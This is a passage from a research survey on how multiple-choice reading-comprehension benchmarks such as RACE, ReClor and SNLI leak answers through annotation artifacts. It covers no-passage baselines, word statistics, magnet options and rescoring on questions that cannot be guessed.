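The first term comes from the no-passage model and the second from the normal one. If the probabilities above change to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 once the model has the passage, the entropy drops from 1.36 to 0.24 bits, so the passage provides about 1.1 bits of information out of a possible 2. A good reading question should have a high value, since the answer is uncertain without the passage and clear with it.

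For a few questions the value was negative, meaning the passage made the model less sure. Liusie and colleagues attributed this to the models being imperfect estimates, because true mutual information can't be negative. But that is true only of an average over passages. A single passage can make even an ideal reader less sure if it contradicts what the reader would otherwise have assumed. The no-passage model did badly on these questions, which is consistent with this explanation.

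To test whether the measures apply to people, three graduate students answered the 100 questions with the lowest entropy and the 100 with the highest, without passages. They got 92% of the first group right and 32% of the second, while the model scored 99% and 24%. The students also answered the 50 questions with the highest mutual information and the 50 with the lowest, first without the passage and then with it. The passage raised their scores by about 70 points on the first group and by less than 25 on the second.

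So people can exploit many of the same weaknesses, and the entropy measure identifies them. But the volunteers answered only questions from the two extremes, so their results don't show how well people would do without passages on RACE++ as a whole. Graduate students also know more than the teenagers for whom teachers wrote most of these exams. On the low-mutual-information questions, the passage improved the model's score by only 3 points, but it may still help a person more.

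Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, give another reason for care with single questions. They used a related entropy measure that covers only the options the model didn't choose. They prompted existing open models and trained none, and the four benchmarks they audited have no reading passages. Different models' rankings of the questions by this measure had almost nothing in common, so they used it only for whole benchmarks. Liusie and colleagues' measure covers all the options and agreed with human volunteers, but they tried it only with ELECTRA. An exam writer would be wise to reject a question only if several models can easily guess its answer.

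### People who answer without the passage

Psychologists knew about this problem long before anyone trained a classifier on RACE. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues gave college undergraduates reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those who did well tended to have higher verbal SAT scores, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. Katz and colleagues concluded that the SAT reading task largely measures things other than reading comprehension.

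Researchers disputed this for years. Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin defended the test in a 1994 commentary, and the Katz group answered with *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, which stressed the high correlation between scores with and without the passages. That correlation is weaker evidence than the above-chance scores without the passages. People with a large vocabulary and wide knowledge are probably better at both guessing and reading, so the two scores would correlate even if the passage mattered a great deal.

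A later reanalysis, *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (Freedle and Kostin, 1996), looked at the clues that questions give about one another. Someone who reads all the questions on a missing passage can often work out its topic and some of its content. The usual classifier can't, because it takes one question and one option at a time. In this respect, a no-passage baseline underestimates what a clever test-taker can do.

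When the SAT changed in 1994, its makers tested whether students could answer the new reading questions without the passages. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, accepted that people can answer some questions this way even on carefully constructed tests. According to Education Week (1994), they gave the questions without passages to 350 high school juniors, who scored above chance but below the 10,000 students who took the full test in a trial, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. If that was the largest gap, the passage made a modest difference on most questions. A 1999 follow-up, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, judged more than 60% of the new test's questions to be flawed.

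Keenan and Betjemann (2006) raised the same problem with the Gray Oral Reading Test, which schools and clinics use to assess reading. The fifth edition asks open-ended questions, and its publisher, PAR, advertises in *GORT-5* that this format makes the questions depend on the passage. Without options, test takers can't eliminate wrong answers, but a question about Make-A-Wish would still be easy for anyone who has heard of the charity.

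### Why a high score doesn't convict the full model

A high score from a model trained without the passage shows that the questions contain a shortcut. It doesn't show that a model trained with the passage relies on it, because that model is trained separately and may have learned to use the passage instead.

Overall accuracy isn't enough to tell whether a model understood the passage or used a shortcut that works without it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of AI systems that judge where other systems went wrong, uses the fact that the difference between two accuracies equals gains minus losses. On RACE++, the gains are the questions that only the normal model gets right, and the losses are those that only the no-passage model gets right. The normal model is 27.7 points more accurate. It gets 15% of the questions wrong, so the losses are between 0 and 15%. The no-passage model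 gets about 57% right, so both models are right on between 42% and 57% of the questions. On all of those, the normal model may have understood the passage or used the same shortcut as the no-passage model.

To find out whether a model ignores part of its input, researchers have to change that part and see whether the answer changes. Srikanth and Rudinger did this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). They studied natural language inference (NLI), where a model reads a first sentence and decides whether a second one is true, false or undetermined. On SNLI, a well-known dataset, a RoBERTa model given only the second sentence scored 70%, against 91% for one given both. Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that a simple model had got right, kept the second sentence and rewrote the first so that the correct answer changed. One second sentence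 is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original first sentence had her walking the ox in a green field, and the new one has the ox carrying her through the Sahara.

If the first sentence of an SNLI example is edited so that the correct answer changes, a model that ignores that sentence will keep its old answer and be wrong. The full RoBERTa model was right on 76% to 90% of the edited examples for five of the six kinds of change, but on only 42% when the answer changed from "undetermined" to "true". Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high score from a model given only part of the input is a warning sign, but does not prove that the full model ignores the rest.

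Elazar and colleagues found that whether a model uses the passage depends on the data. They automated the test by replacing the passage or first sentence with one from a randomly chosen example and counting how often a model changed its answer. On three reading sets, twelve fine-tuned models changed their answers at least 95% of the time, even though models trained on questions alone had beaten the simplest baseline on those sets by 32 to 71 points. On MNLI, an inference set, the fine-tuned models changed their answers only 47% to 82% of the time, so many of their predictions rested on the second sentence alone.

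A random passage is easy to notice, however. As Elazar and colleagues admit, a model could pass their test just by checking whether the passage and question share words. Their reading datasets also let a model reply that there is no answer, which RACE doesn't. The results therefore give reason to expect that a RACE classifier uses its passages, but they don't show that it uses them well.

### Why a low score doesn't prove the data clean

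A low partial-input score rules out only shortcuts in the part of the input the model was given. Feng and colleagues showed this by building a dataset with a trivial flaw that no partial-input baseline can detect. They added a code word to each sentence of an SNLI pair so that the two words together determined the answer. For instance, if the first sentence contained A, then B in the second meant "true", D meant "undetermined" and F meant "false". One code word alone doesn't help predict the answer, but a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

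They then found a real case in SNLI, where a BERT model given only the second sentence of each pair scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised the score to 74.6%, so the model could now solve about 15% of the questions that had seemed to need the whole first sentence. In one of these, the second sentence says that a young boy is crying and the added noun is "camera". A person learns nothing from that word, but in the training examples children near cameras tend to be smiling, so the model correctly answered "false".

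A no-passage baseline can't detect shortcuts that match words between the passage and the options, such as searching the Mina passage for "sister". The 57.3% on RACE++ therefore doesn't include these shortcuts.

The result also depends on how strong the partial-input model is. Feng and colleagues point to SWAG, a multiple-choice set whose makers picked the wrong answers to defeat partial-input models and other simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model that was given the full input, then solved it easily.

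## Finding the features that give the answer away

A no-passage baseline shows how many questions a model can answer without the passage, but not which features it uses to do so. To find those features, researchers count words in right and wrong options, or change a question in a way that shouldn't affect a reader's answer and see whether the model's answer changes.

### How question writers leave clues

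A question writer has to make the true option defensible, so they may add a qualification or a precise detail. The false options only have to look plausible, and the writer usually needs three of them, which encourages stock tricks. *MedQA-MM* (2026), which covers medical questions about images, lists typical results. The right option may be longer or more specific than the others, or it may name a procedure while the distractors name diagnoses. Sometimes two options differ by one important word, which suggests that one of them is right.

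Schwartz, Sap and colleagues showed in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (2017) that people write differently depending on the writing task they are given. They studied a test in which crowd workers had read the first four sentences of a story and written one ending that fitted and one that didn't. In one story, John acts silly to impress a girl at work and then confesses why. In the right ending she gives him a second chance, and in the wrong one John is happy about being rejected. The same person wrote both endings, so differences between writers can't reveal the right one. The test's makers had also checked that nine simple programs scored about chance.

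Schwartz and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the endings alone, using their length and short sequences of words and letters. It labelled 64.5% of single endings correctly. When it chose between the two endings of a story, where chance is 50%, it was right 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points below the best published result. Wrong endings had fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates", and right endings had more exclamation marks.

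Instructions to writers can also leave clues. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied SNLI, the inference dataset described earlier. Crowd workers were each shown a sentence and wrote one that was definitely true given the first, one that might be true and one that was false. The guidelines gave the example of two dogs running through a field. The sample answers, in the same order, were that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and that the pets are sitting on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the words most typical of true sentences, and phrases giving a purpose, like "to catch a stick", became typical of sentences that might be true. "Cat" was a sign of a false sentence, probably because many of the source photographs showed dogs and workers swapped the animal.

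Teachers wrote RACE's questions, and they may be more careful than crowd workers. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use for writing questions. It found more flaws in questions written by crowd workers or computers than in questions from student exams. RACE was not among the 12, but options-only scores above 40% on it show that teachers' answer options also contain clues to the correct answer.

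### Counting words and measuring length

The simplest check is to count how often a word appears in right options. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *ReClor*, did this for the dataset of that name, which they compiled mostly from the GMAT and LSAT, the American admission tests for business and law schools. For each token $t$ (a word or a piece of one), they calculated

$$p(\text{right} \mid t) = \frac{\text{count}(t, \text{right})}{\text{count}(t)}$$

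With four options per question, a token unrelated to the answer should have about 25% of its occurrences in correct options. Among tokens that appeared at least twenty times in the training options, "motive" had the highest share, with 15 of its 23 occurrences (65.2%) in correct options. "Thereby" had 56.0% of its 25 occurrences in correct options, and three other words each had 52.0% of 25.

Some of these figures are probably luck. If a word appears 25 times and has no connection to the right answer, there is about a 1 in 300 chance that at least 13 of its occurrences fall in right options, which was enough for a place in the top ten. Anyone who searches a large vocabulary will find a few such words. "Motive" is harder to dismiss as luck, because a result that extreme would happen by chance only about once in 18,000 tries. But even if the clue is real, a model that always chose the option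 with "motive" in it would get only about nine more of the 4,638 questions right than by random guessing.

Option length is also easy to measure. In ReClor's training set, right options are about 6% longer than wrong ones, averaging 23.06 tokens against 21.82. Si and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 35% on the larger part of MCTest, a set of children's stories with four-option questions written by crowd workers. The same rule scores only about 29% on RACE, and on the exam questions in DREAM it gains just one point over guessing. Length still influences some newer models, though. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that models that answer questions about images tend to prefer longer options when the visual differences are subtle.

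Some clues show up only when the options are compared with text outside the dataset. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, measured how common each option's subject is in a large body of such text. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, far more Wikipedia text will be about Paris. Their program retrieved the passages closest to all the options together, then assigned each passage to the option it resembled most. On university exams and school science questions, the right option tended to be assigned more passages than the distractors. Always choosing the option with the most passages, which requires neither the question nor an answer key, scored up to 9.0% above random guessing. Distractors written by language models often showed a similar pattern, so replacing the human writer may not remove this clue.

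None of these rules comes close to the 49.0% that an options-only classifier scored on ReClor. The classifier must be combining many weak clues, or using clues that nobody has thought to count.

### Words that the passage and an option share

A test-taker can also choose the option whose words appear in the passage. To see how much BERT depends on this, Si and colleagues fine-tuned it normally, then shuffled the words of the question and all its wrong options and added them to the end of each test passage. They reshuffled whenever a wrong option came out intact, so the added text never stated a wrong answer.

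In one passage, a person wakes at 7:00. The question asks what time they wake up, and the options are "9:00 am" and "seven o'clock". The added text is "time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?" A reader would presumably ignore it, but it contains pieces of the wrong option and none of the right one.

| Dataset | Random guessing | BERT, original passages | BERT, scrambled words added |
|---|---|---|---|
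| RACE middle school | 25.0% | 75.6% | 41.0% |
| RACE high school | 25.0% | 64.7% | 34.5% |
| MCTest (larger part) | 25.0% | 69.3% | 31.6% |
| DREAM | 33.3% | 62.8% | 42.0% |
| MCScript | 50.0% | 87.7% | 36.2% |

Across the seven datasets tested, accuracy fell by an average of 49.5% of its original value. The MCScript result is the most informative because BERT scored well below 50%, which is about what random guessing would score. If the extra words had only confused BERT, its score should have fallen towards 50%, so they must have pulled it towards the wrong option.

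Si and colleagues also followed this effect word by word. A story about ordering pizza comes with the question "When did they bring total $38.25?" The right option is "when pizza delivered" and the distractor is "at the counter". They replaced the distractor with a meaningless scramble of its own words and those of a passage sentence about finding a number to call, adding one word at a time. With the distractor empty, BERT gave the right option a probability of 0.89. Adding "number" cut the probability from 0.79 to 0.46, perhaps because the question contains a number. By the last word it was 0.10.

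These tests show that BERT's choices depend heavily on shared words. BERT may use other cues too, since it stayed above chance on both parts of RACE. It had also never trained on passages that end in gibberish, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. Si and colleagues didn't give the altered passages to people, so the assumption that readers would ignore the added text is reasonable but untested.

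### Options that attract a classifier on any question

The irrelevant options that fine-tuned models favoured in the experiments by Lin and colleagues came to light through a simple method. Because the classifier scores each option separately, a researcher can add a fifth option to a question without changing the scores of the other four. Lin and colleagues collected 8,372 options from other RACE passages and added each of them to 346 test questions. For each added option $k$ they calculated an interference score:

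$$T_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[S(o_k) > \max_j S(o_{i,j})\right]$$

$S(o_k)$ is the classifier's score for the added option on question $i$, $S(o_{i,j})$ is its score for original option $j$, and $N$ is the number of questions. The bracket counts as 1 if the added option beats all four original ones and 0 otherwise. $T_k$ is the share of questions on which the classifier would choose the irrelevant option, which should be 0 for a good reader.

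The highest scores, around 0.8, went to options that combine others, such as "all the above". Lin and colleagues call such attractive options magnet options. Ordinary statements could be magnets too, such as "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie", which had an average score of about 0.34. Different models tended to favor the same options, with an average correlation of about 0.76, which suggests that they learned the preference from RACE.

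They then replaced one distractor in each test question with a magnet option and left everything else unchanged.

| Model | Original options | One distractor becomes "A, B and C" | One distractor becomes the movie statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 61.4% | 9.4% | 38.1% |
| BERT-large | 68.1% | 16.7% | 52.4% |
| ALBERT-base | 68.3% | 21.7% | 33.4% |
| ALBERT-large | 75.2% | 6.4% | 50.6% |
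| RoBERTa-base | 73.8% | 16.6% | 65.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6% | 29.7% | 79.8% |

RoBERTa-large, which matched laboratory students on the original questions, fell almost to chance when one distractor became "A, B and C". This is a real failure, but it partly reflects the classifier's design. Judging "A, B and C" requires judging the other three options, and the classifier scores each option without access to the others. At best, it can learn how often such options are right in the training questions. The movie statement is a fairer test of reading because the passage and question are enough to reject it. RoBERTa-large, the strongest model, was the least affected by it, losing 4.8 points, while BERT-base lost 23 and ALBERT-base 35.

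Twenty people scored 90% on ten unaltered questions and 94% on ten with a magnet option. The two sets contained different questions, so the four-point rise isn't evidence that the magnet option helped, but a fall like RoBERTa's would have been obvious.

Lin and colleagues removed most of the problem by retraining, though they tried this only on the smaller "base" models. They gave every training question a fifth option that was always wrong, picked at random from the 400 strongest magnets, so each magnet appeared about 220 times. RoBERTa-base then scored 72.5% against "A, B and C", up from 16.6%, while its score on unaltered questions slipped from 73.8% to 72.3%. Magnets left out of the retraining also lost much of their effect. With the movie statement in place of a distractor, the retrained model scored 77.8%, better than on the original questions, presumably because it had one fewer real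 distractor to reject.

The method only addresses options that are attractive on their own, so it can leave in clues that depend on the question's wording or on words shared with the passage.

### An argument test that BERT passed without following the argument

In an extreme case, such clues can account for almost everything a model has learned. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a test in which each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

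BERT's best run scored 77%, against an average of 79.8% for people without training in the task. This surprised Niven and Kao, because the items need background knowledge that nobody had supplied. One clue was the word "not". In 64% of the items, only one of the two warrants contains it, and that warrant is correct in 61% of those items. When they trained BERT on the warrants without the claims or reasons, its best run still scored 71%.

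They explain the other six points as four that BERT gained from seeing the reasons plus two from seeing the claims. This is weak evidence, because each figure is the best of many runs and the runs varied a lot. The word "not" doesn't explain the score by itself either. On the test questions, it pointed to the right warrant only 52% of the time, so BERT must have used other clues.

Their last experiment is much more convincing. For every item they added a mirror image, with the claim negated and the other warrant now correct. For example, when the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is then right once and wrong once, so no feature of a warrant alone can reveal the answer. A model that ignores the claim will choose the same warrant both times and score exactly 50%. BERT's median score was 50.5% and its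 best was 53.3%.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That seems fair for this test, which has only 1,210 training items. The conclusion doesn't carry over to RACE++, where seeing the passage raised a classifier's score by 28 points. But the test shows that a score within three points of the human score can come almost entirely from artifacts.

### Why training finds these features

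Training strengthens any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it involves understanding. Even a single word can lower it. On a ReClor question where one option contains "motive", a model that guesses blindly has a loss of about 1.39. If the model gives that option a probability of 65.2% and splits the rest evenly, its average loss on such questions drops to about 1.03.

Weak features can also add up. Each one may raise an option's score only a little, but after the softmax, adding to a score multiplies the option's odds. Suppose a feature makes an option 1.5 times as likely to be right as one without it. If one option has this feature and the other three don't, its probability is $1.5/(1.5+3)$, or 33%. If it has four such features, all independent, the factor is $1.5^4$, about 5.1, and its probability is $5.1/(5.1+3)$, or 63%. A person reading the options would hardly notice any of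 the four. This is how a classifier could score 49% on ReClor without the passage or question, even though the strongest word in the dataset helps on only a handful of questions.

Neural networks also tend to rely on simple features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks on artificial data and images in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature, although they could learn the complex ones when the researchers removed the simple one. This fits the 2021 experiments by Lai and colleagues, in which BERT learned the easy versions of questions in fewer steps than the hard ones.

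*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of when a network will learn more than a simple feature. It treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The length of a description is $L + Nd$, where $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe a rule, $N$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the average number of bits per example that the rule fails to predict.

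Suppose, for illustration, that a crude shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.8 bits per example unexplained, while real reading takes 10,000 bits and leaves 0.3. The shortcut gives the shorter total description up to 19,800 examples, and reading does after that. If a third rule that reads and also exploits subtle artifacts takes 30,000 bits and leaves 0.1, it gives the shortest description beyond 100,000 examples. So more data first moves a network away from a crude shortcut and can later move it towards subtler ones.

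Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, with colour as the simple clue and small watermarks as the complicated one. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. Those networks started from random weights, whereas a pretrained encoder has already learned a lot about English, which should make reading easier to learn and bring the first switch earlier. Nobody has worked out where RACE's 88,000 training questions fall relative to these switches.

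### Why a larger dataset gives more away

A larger dataset also makes small imbalances easier to detect. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single feature in a test of language understanding should give any information about the answer. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because it can be sarcastic or follow a "not". They call a task that meets this strict standard a competency problem. If the task has two equally common labels, each label has a probability of 50% given any one word.

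People who write examples don't meet the standard. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who thinks of balanced examples but sometimes discards one. If an example contains a certain word and has the "wrong" label for it, the writer throws it away with probability $r$ and thinks of another. Among the examples that remain, the word appears with its favoured label in a share of

$$p = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

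A writer who discards one such example in ten ($r = 0.1$) produces a share of 52.6% where a fair one would produce 50%. Collecting more examples from the same writers doesn't change this number, but it does make the number easier to tell apart from luck. The share that a word must exceed to stand out is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the word occurs and $z$ sets how strict the test is. The table uses a $z$ of 2.33, which gives a fair word a 1% chance of looking biased, and a $z$ of 4.96, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm among 28,000 words to about 1%.

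| Occurrences of the word | Share needed, one word tested | Share needed, 28,000 words tested |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.7% | 74.8% |
| 1,000 | 53.7% | 57.8% |
| 10,000 | 51.2% | 52.5% |
| 100,000 | 50.4% | 50.8% |

The word with a share of 52.6% fails both tests after 1,000 occurrences, passes the first at about 2,000, and passes the strict one at about 9,000. Dataset size has a similar effect on a model in training. In a small dataset, a true imbalance of this size is hard to distinguish from accidental ones, and a model that learns them all gains little on new questions. True imbalances stand out in a large dataset, and they also appear in the test set because the same sort of people wrote it.

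Gardner and colleagues applied the strict test to SNLI and found many more suspicious words than earlier studies had, including ordinary ones like "for", "to" and "near". They found far fewer in a random 24% of the data. They also showed single words to an ALBERT model trained on SNLI. It gave the associated label 8 to 15 points more probability for the most suspicious words than for the least suspicious. The gap was only 2.2 points for a RoBERTa model trained on about a hundredth as much data from a different inference dataset. One-word inputs are unnatural, so these figures may not match how the models treat the words in full sentences, and the two models differ in more than the amount of training data.

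Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing every word can't completely solve the problem. Suppose the training data is "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Every word appears once with each label, so the data meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing pairs of words would leave clues in groups of three, but balancing every combination would leave the model nothing to learn from.

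They also object that a model *should* know what is usually true, such as that people are happy to receive gifts, because readers routinely rely on such assumptions. This is a good reason to keep them in training data, but a weaker reason to keep them in a reading test, where a test-taker who picks the sensible option without reading the passage gets the same mark as one who read it.

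## Rescoring on questions that cannot be guessed

One way to exclude guessing from a reading score is to find the questions models can answer without the passage and score the rest separately. Yu and colleagues did this for ReClor, the dataset in which "motive" was the word most typical of correct options.

ReClor has 6,138 questions. About 91% come from real GMAT and LSAT papers and the rest from practice exams. Its passages average 74 words, against 322 in RACE, but its options are about four times as long as RACE's. The original exams offered five options, and Yu and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random from each question so that their copying would count as fair use.

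In one item, the passage says that where headlights are optional in good visibility, drivers who always use them have fewer collisions. It also says that making headlights compulsory at all times doesn't reduce the number of collisions. The question asks what would resolve this discrepancy. The right option is that only very careful drivers use headlights when the law doesn't require it. Another option, that a headlight law is not especially difficult to enforce, is plausible but doesn't explain the discrepancy.

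### Splitting the test questions

Yu and colleagues sorted the 1,000 test questions into two sets, called EASY and HARD:

1. They took five pretrained models (GPT, GPT-2 and the smaller "base" versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa) and trained each on ReClor's training questions, showing it only the answer options.
2. They trained each model four times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training.
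3. For each model, they listed the test questions that all four runs got right.
4. A question went into EASY if it was on at least one of the five lists, and into HARD otherwise.

In symbols, if $C_{m,s}$ is the set of questions that model $m$ answers correctly with seed $s$, then

$$\text{EASY} = \bigcup_{m=1}^{5}\;\bigcap_{s=1}^{4} C_{m,s}$$

The average run scored 42% to 43%. Each model's list had 200 to 245 questions, and the lists overlapped only partly, so together they covered 440. The remaining 560 became HARD. The four seeds are meant to exclude lucky guesses, since a blind guesser would get only about four of the 1,000 questions (0.39%) right all four times.

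### Where the classifier's lead comes from

Yu and colleagues' strongest model was RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on RACE and then on ReClor. It beat the graduate students who took a portion of the same test.

| | All test questions | EASY | HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, options only | 43.2% | 69.5% | 22.5% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on ReClor | 55.6% | 75.5% | 40.0% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on RACE, then ReClor | 65.1% | 78.9% | 54.3% |
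| Graduate students | 63.0% | 57.1% | 67.2% |

The model's total is the average of its two scores, weighted by the size of each set:

$$0.44 \times 78.9 + 0.56 \times 54.3 = 34.7 + 30.4 = 65.1$$

The same weights give the students 62.8, slightly below their reported 63.0 because their sample had a slightly different mix of questions. The model's lead on EASY adds 9.6 points and its deficit on HARD subtracts 7.2, leaving it 2.4 points ahead overall. That lead comes entirely from EASY questions, which a model can often answer without seeing the question text.

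Training on RACE beforehand raised RoBERTa-large's score by 3.4 points on EASY and 14.3 on HARD. RACE seems to have taught the model something about relating a passage to a question, despite its own artifacts, since learning mainly the habits of exam writers should have helped more on EASY. In XLNet-large, another model Yu and colleagues tested, the gain was clearest on question types that need less logic, such as finding an argument's main point.

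### Ten students and a hundred questions

The human score comes from only ten graduate students at one university, who each answered ten questions. For a score of 63% on 100 questions, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is about 4.8 points. The students' true average could easily be ten points higher or lower, so the model's overall lead of two points is too small to be meaningful by itself.

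The scores on the two sets are based on even fewer answers. The percentages fit a sample in which the students got 24 of 42 EASY questions and 39 of 58 HARD ones right. At the model's rates, they would have got about 33 of the EASY questions and 31 of the HARD ones right. The students therefore did worse than the model by about nine EASY questions and better by about eight HARD ones.

These results support part of the argument. The model's lead on EASY is about 2.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. Its deficit on HARD is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive. The firmest result is that the model does 25 points worse on HARD than on EASY, while the students do 10 points better. This 35-point contrast is more than three times its standard error. The students' 10-point difference could be chance, as Yu and colleagues accept.

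The students may also have been a weak sample of human readers. Kawabata and Sugawara (2023), in *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, collected three online workers' answers to each of 943 ReClor training questions. The workers' majority vote was correct on about 91.5% of the questions, 11.2 points above the best model, LLaMA 2 70B.

A majority vote overstates how accurate its individual voters are. If three people make mistakes independently, each needs to be right only about 82% of the time for their vote to reach 91.5%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, each must be right more often. LLaMA 2 scored 80.3%, close to the lower estimate for a single worker but far below the vote. Kawabata and Sugawara had also dropped 257 questions for which they couldn't get a usable set of written reasons, and those were probably less clear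 than the rest. Even so, 82% is far above the students' 63%, and RoBERTa-large would have no lead over readers this accurate.

### How the split lowers some scores

A set chosen because certain models failed on it will make those models look bad. If a test's options contained no clues and a model had a fixed but meaningless preference on every question, the model would get about a quarter of the questions right in all four runs. Those questions would go into EASY, and the model would score zero on the HARD questions that remain, so the split would show an enormous gap even though the test has no artifacts.

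Using four seeds doesn't fully prevent this. The 0.39% figure holds only if the runs guess independently, but they start from the same pretrained weights and learn from the same questions, so every run can end up with the same odd preference for some phrase.

The effect is probably strongest for the five models used to split the questions. Given the full input, they scored between 23.8% and 30.9% on HARD, and Yu and colleagues cite near-random performance as evidence that such models can't reason. But the scores are low partly because of how the questions were chosen.

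For RoBERTa-large the distortion looks small. It was not one of the five, and its options-only version scored 22.5% on HARD, 2.5 points below chance. If its guesses succeed at that rate, the earlier formula for reading and guessing implies that it read successfully on about 41% of the HARD questions. If its guesses had succeeded at the normal 25%, it would have scored 55.8%, closing 1.5 points of its 12.9-point gap with the students. When the model sees the question and options but not the passage, it scores 25.2% on HARD, so there may be no penalty to correct.

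HARD also does not rule out every shortcut. The split removes questions that five models from 2018 and 2019 could answer reliably from the options alone. A stronger model may find clues that those five missed, and a model that has the passage can still pick an option by matching words between the two.

### Later scores on HARD

Researchers kept treating the students' score as the one to beat. *Logiformer* (2022) reports passing human performance by 0.5 points, and *PathReasoner* (2024) reports 64.1% against the students' 63.0%. On the test the students took, these margins equal half a question and about one question.

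Other papers report scores on both sets. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text*, built a system called LReasoner. It picks out the "if" statements in a passage, derives what follows from them, and adds the results to the classifier's input as text. They also trained it on passages with altered logic, so that it had to notice a missing "not" or a reversed condition. Li (2025), in *LFC-DA*, generated training pairs from logical formulas. Wang, Jian and Yang (2024), in *Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension*, fine-tuned language models to write out their reasoning about every option, and also tested two OpenAI models with three solved examples in the prompt.

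| Model | All | EASY | HARD | EASY minus HARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large with Li's extra training | 59.7% | 75.5% | 47.1% | 28.3 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, fine-tuned | 66.5% | 76.6% | 58.6% | 18.0 |
| LReasoner, built on ALBERT-xxlarge | 70.7% | 81.1% | 62.5% | 18.6 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned to write its reasoning | 71.2% | 78.8% | 65.2% | 13.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned to write its reasoning | 71.0% | 77.3% | 66.0% | 11.3 |
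| GPT-3.5, three examples in the prompt | 58.2% | 61.8% | 55.4% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, three examples in the prompt | 89.3% | 90.5% | 88.4% | 2.1 |

The fine-tuned models improved mostly on HARD. Their best score there rose 26 points from plain RoBERTa-large's 40.0%, while EASY scores stayed between 75% and 81%. Wang, Zhong and colleagues combined several models into an ensemble, which they describe as the first system to outscore the students on both sets.

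GPT-3.5 scored lower overall than most of the fine-tuned models, but its scores on EASY and HARD were similar. It matched the RACE-trained RoBERTa-large on HARD and trailed it by 17 points on EASY. This is what we would expect from a model that never trained on ReClor's answer key.

GPT-4o beat the students by 21 points on HARD. Contamination could account for some of this lead, since Yu and colleagues took their questions from open websites and books. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) avoided this problem by testing models on an LSAT from April 2025, which is later than any of their training data. On its 50 logical reasoning questions, the kind that ReClor draws on, six large reasoning models scored between 92% and 100%. Two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored 54% and 46%, so the questions were not trivial.

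Ku didn't separate guessable questions from the rest, but this matters little at such high scores. If 44% of the questions were guessable, as in ReClor, and a model got all of them right, it would still need about 86% on the others to score 92% overall, and about 96% to score 98%. To score 65% it would need only about 38% on the others, so guessing could hide weak reading at that level.

The LSAT also provides a better human comparison than ten students. The median student admitted to Harvard Law School scored 174 out of 180. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed one question on the whole test, including the reading section, a result that still converts to 180. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking missed none.

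### Writing questions that are harder to guess

Splitting a finished test leaves the bad questions in it. Berzak and colleagues tried to write better questions for OneStopQA, which uses 30 Guardian articles that editors had rewritten at two simpler levels for learners of English. It has 486 questions, three per paragraph, and each one works with all three versions of the text.

Every question has the same four kinds of option. One paragraph is about Bolivia's right to let its indigenous people chew coca leaves despite a 1961 convention on drugs, and its question asks for the convention's purpose.

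| Option | What it must be | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct, and normally not worded as in the passage | Regulating international policy on drugs |
| B | A plausible misunderstanding of the sentences that contain the answer | Discussing whether indigenous Bolivians may chew coca |
| C | Based on some other part of the passage | Discussing the legal status of Bolivia's constitution |
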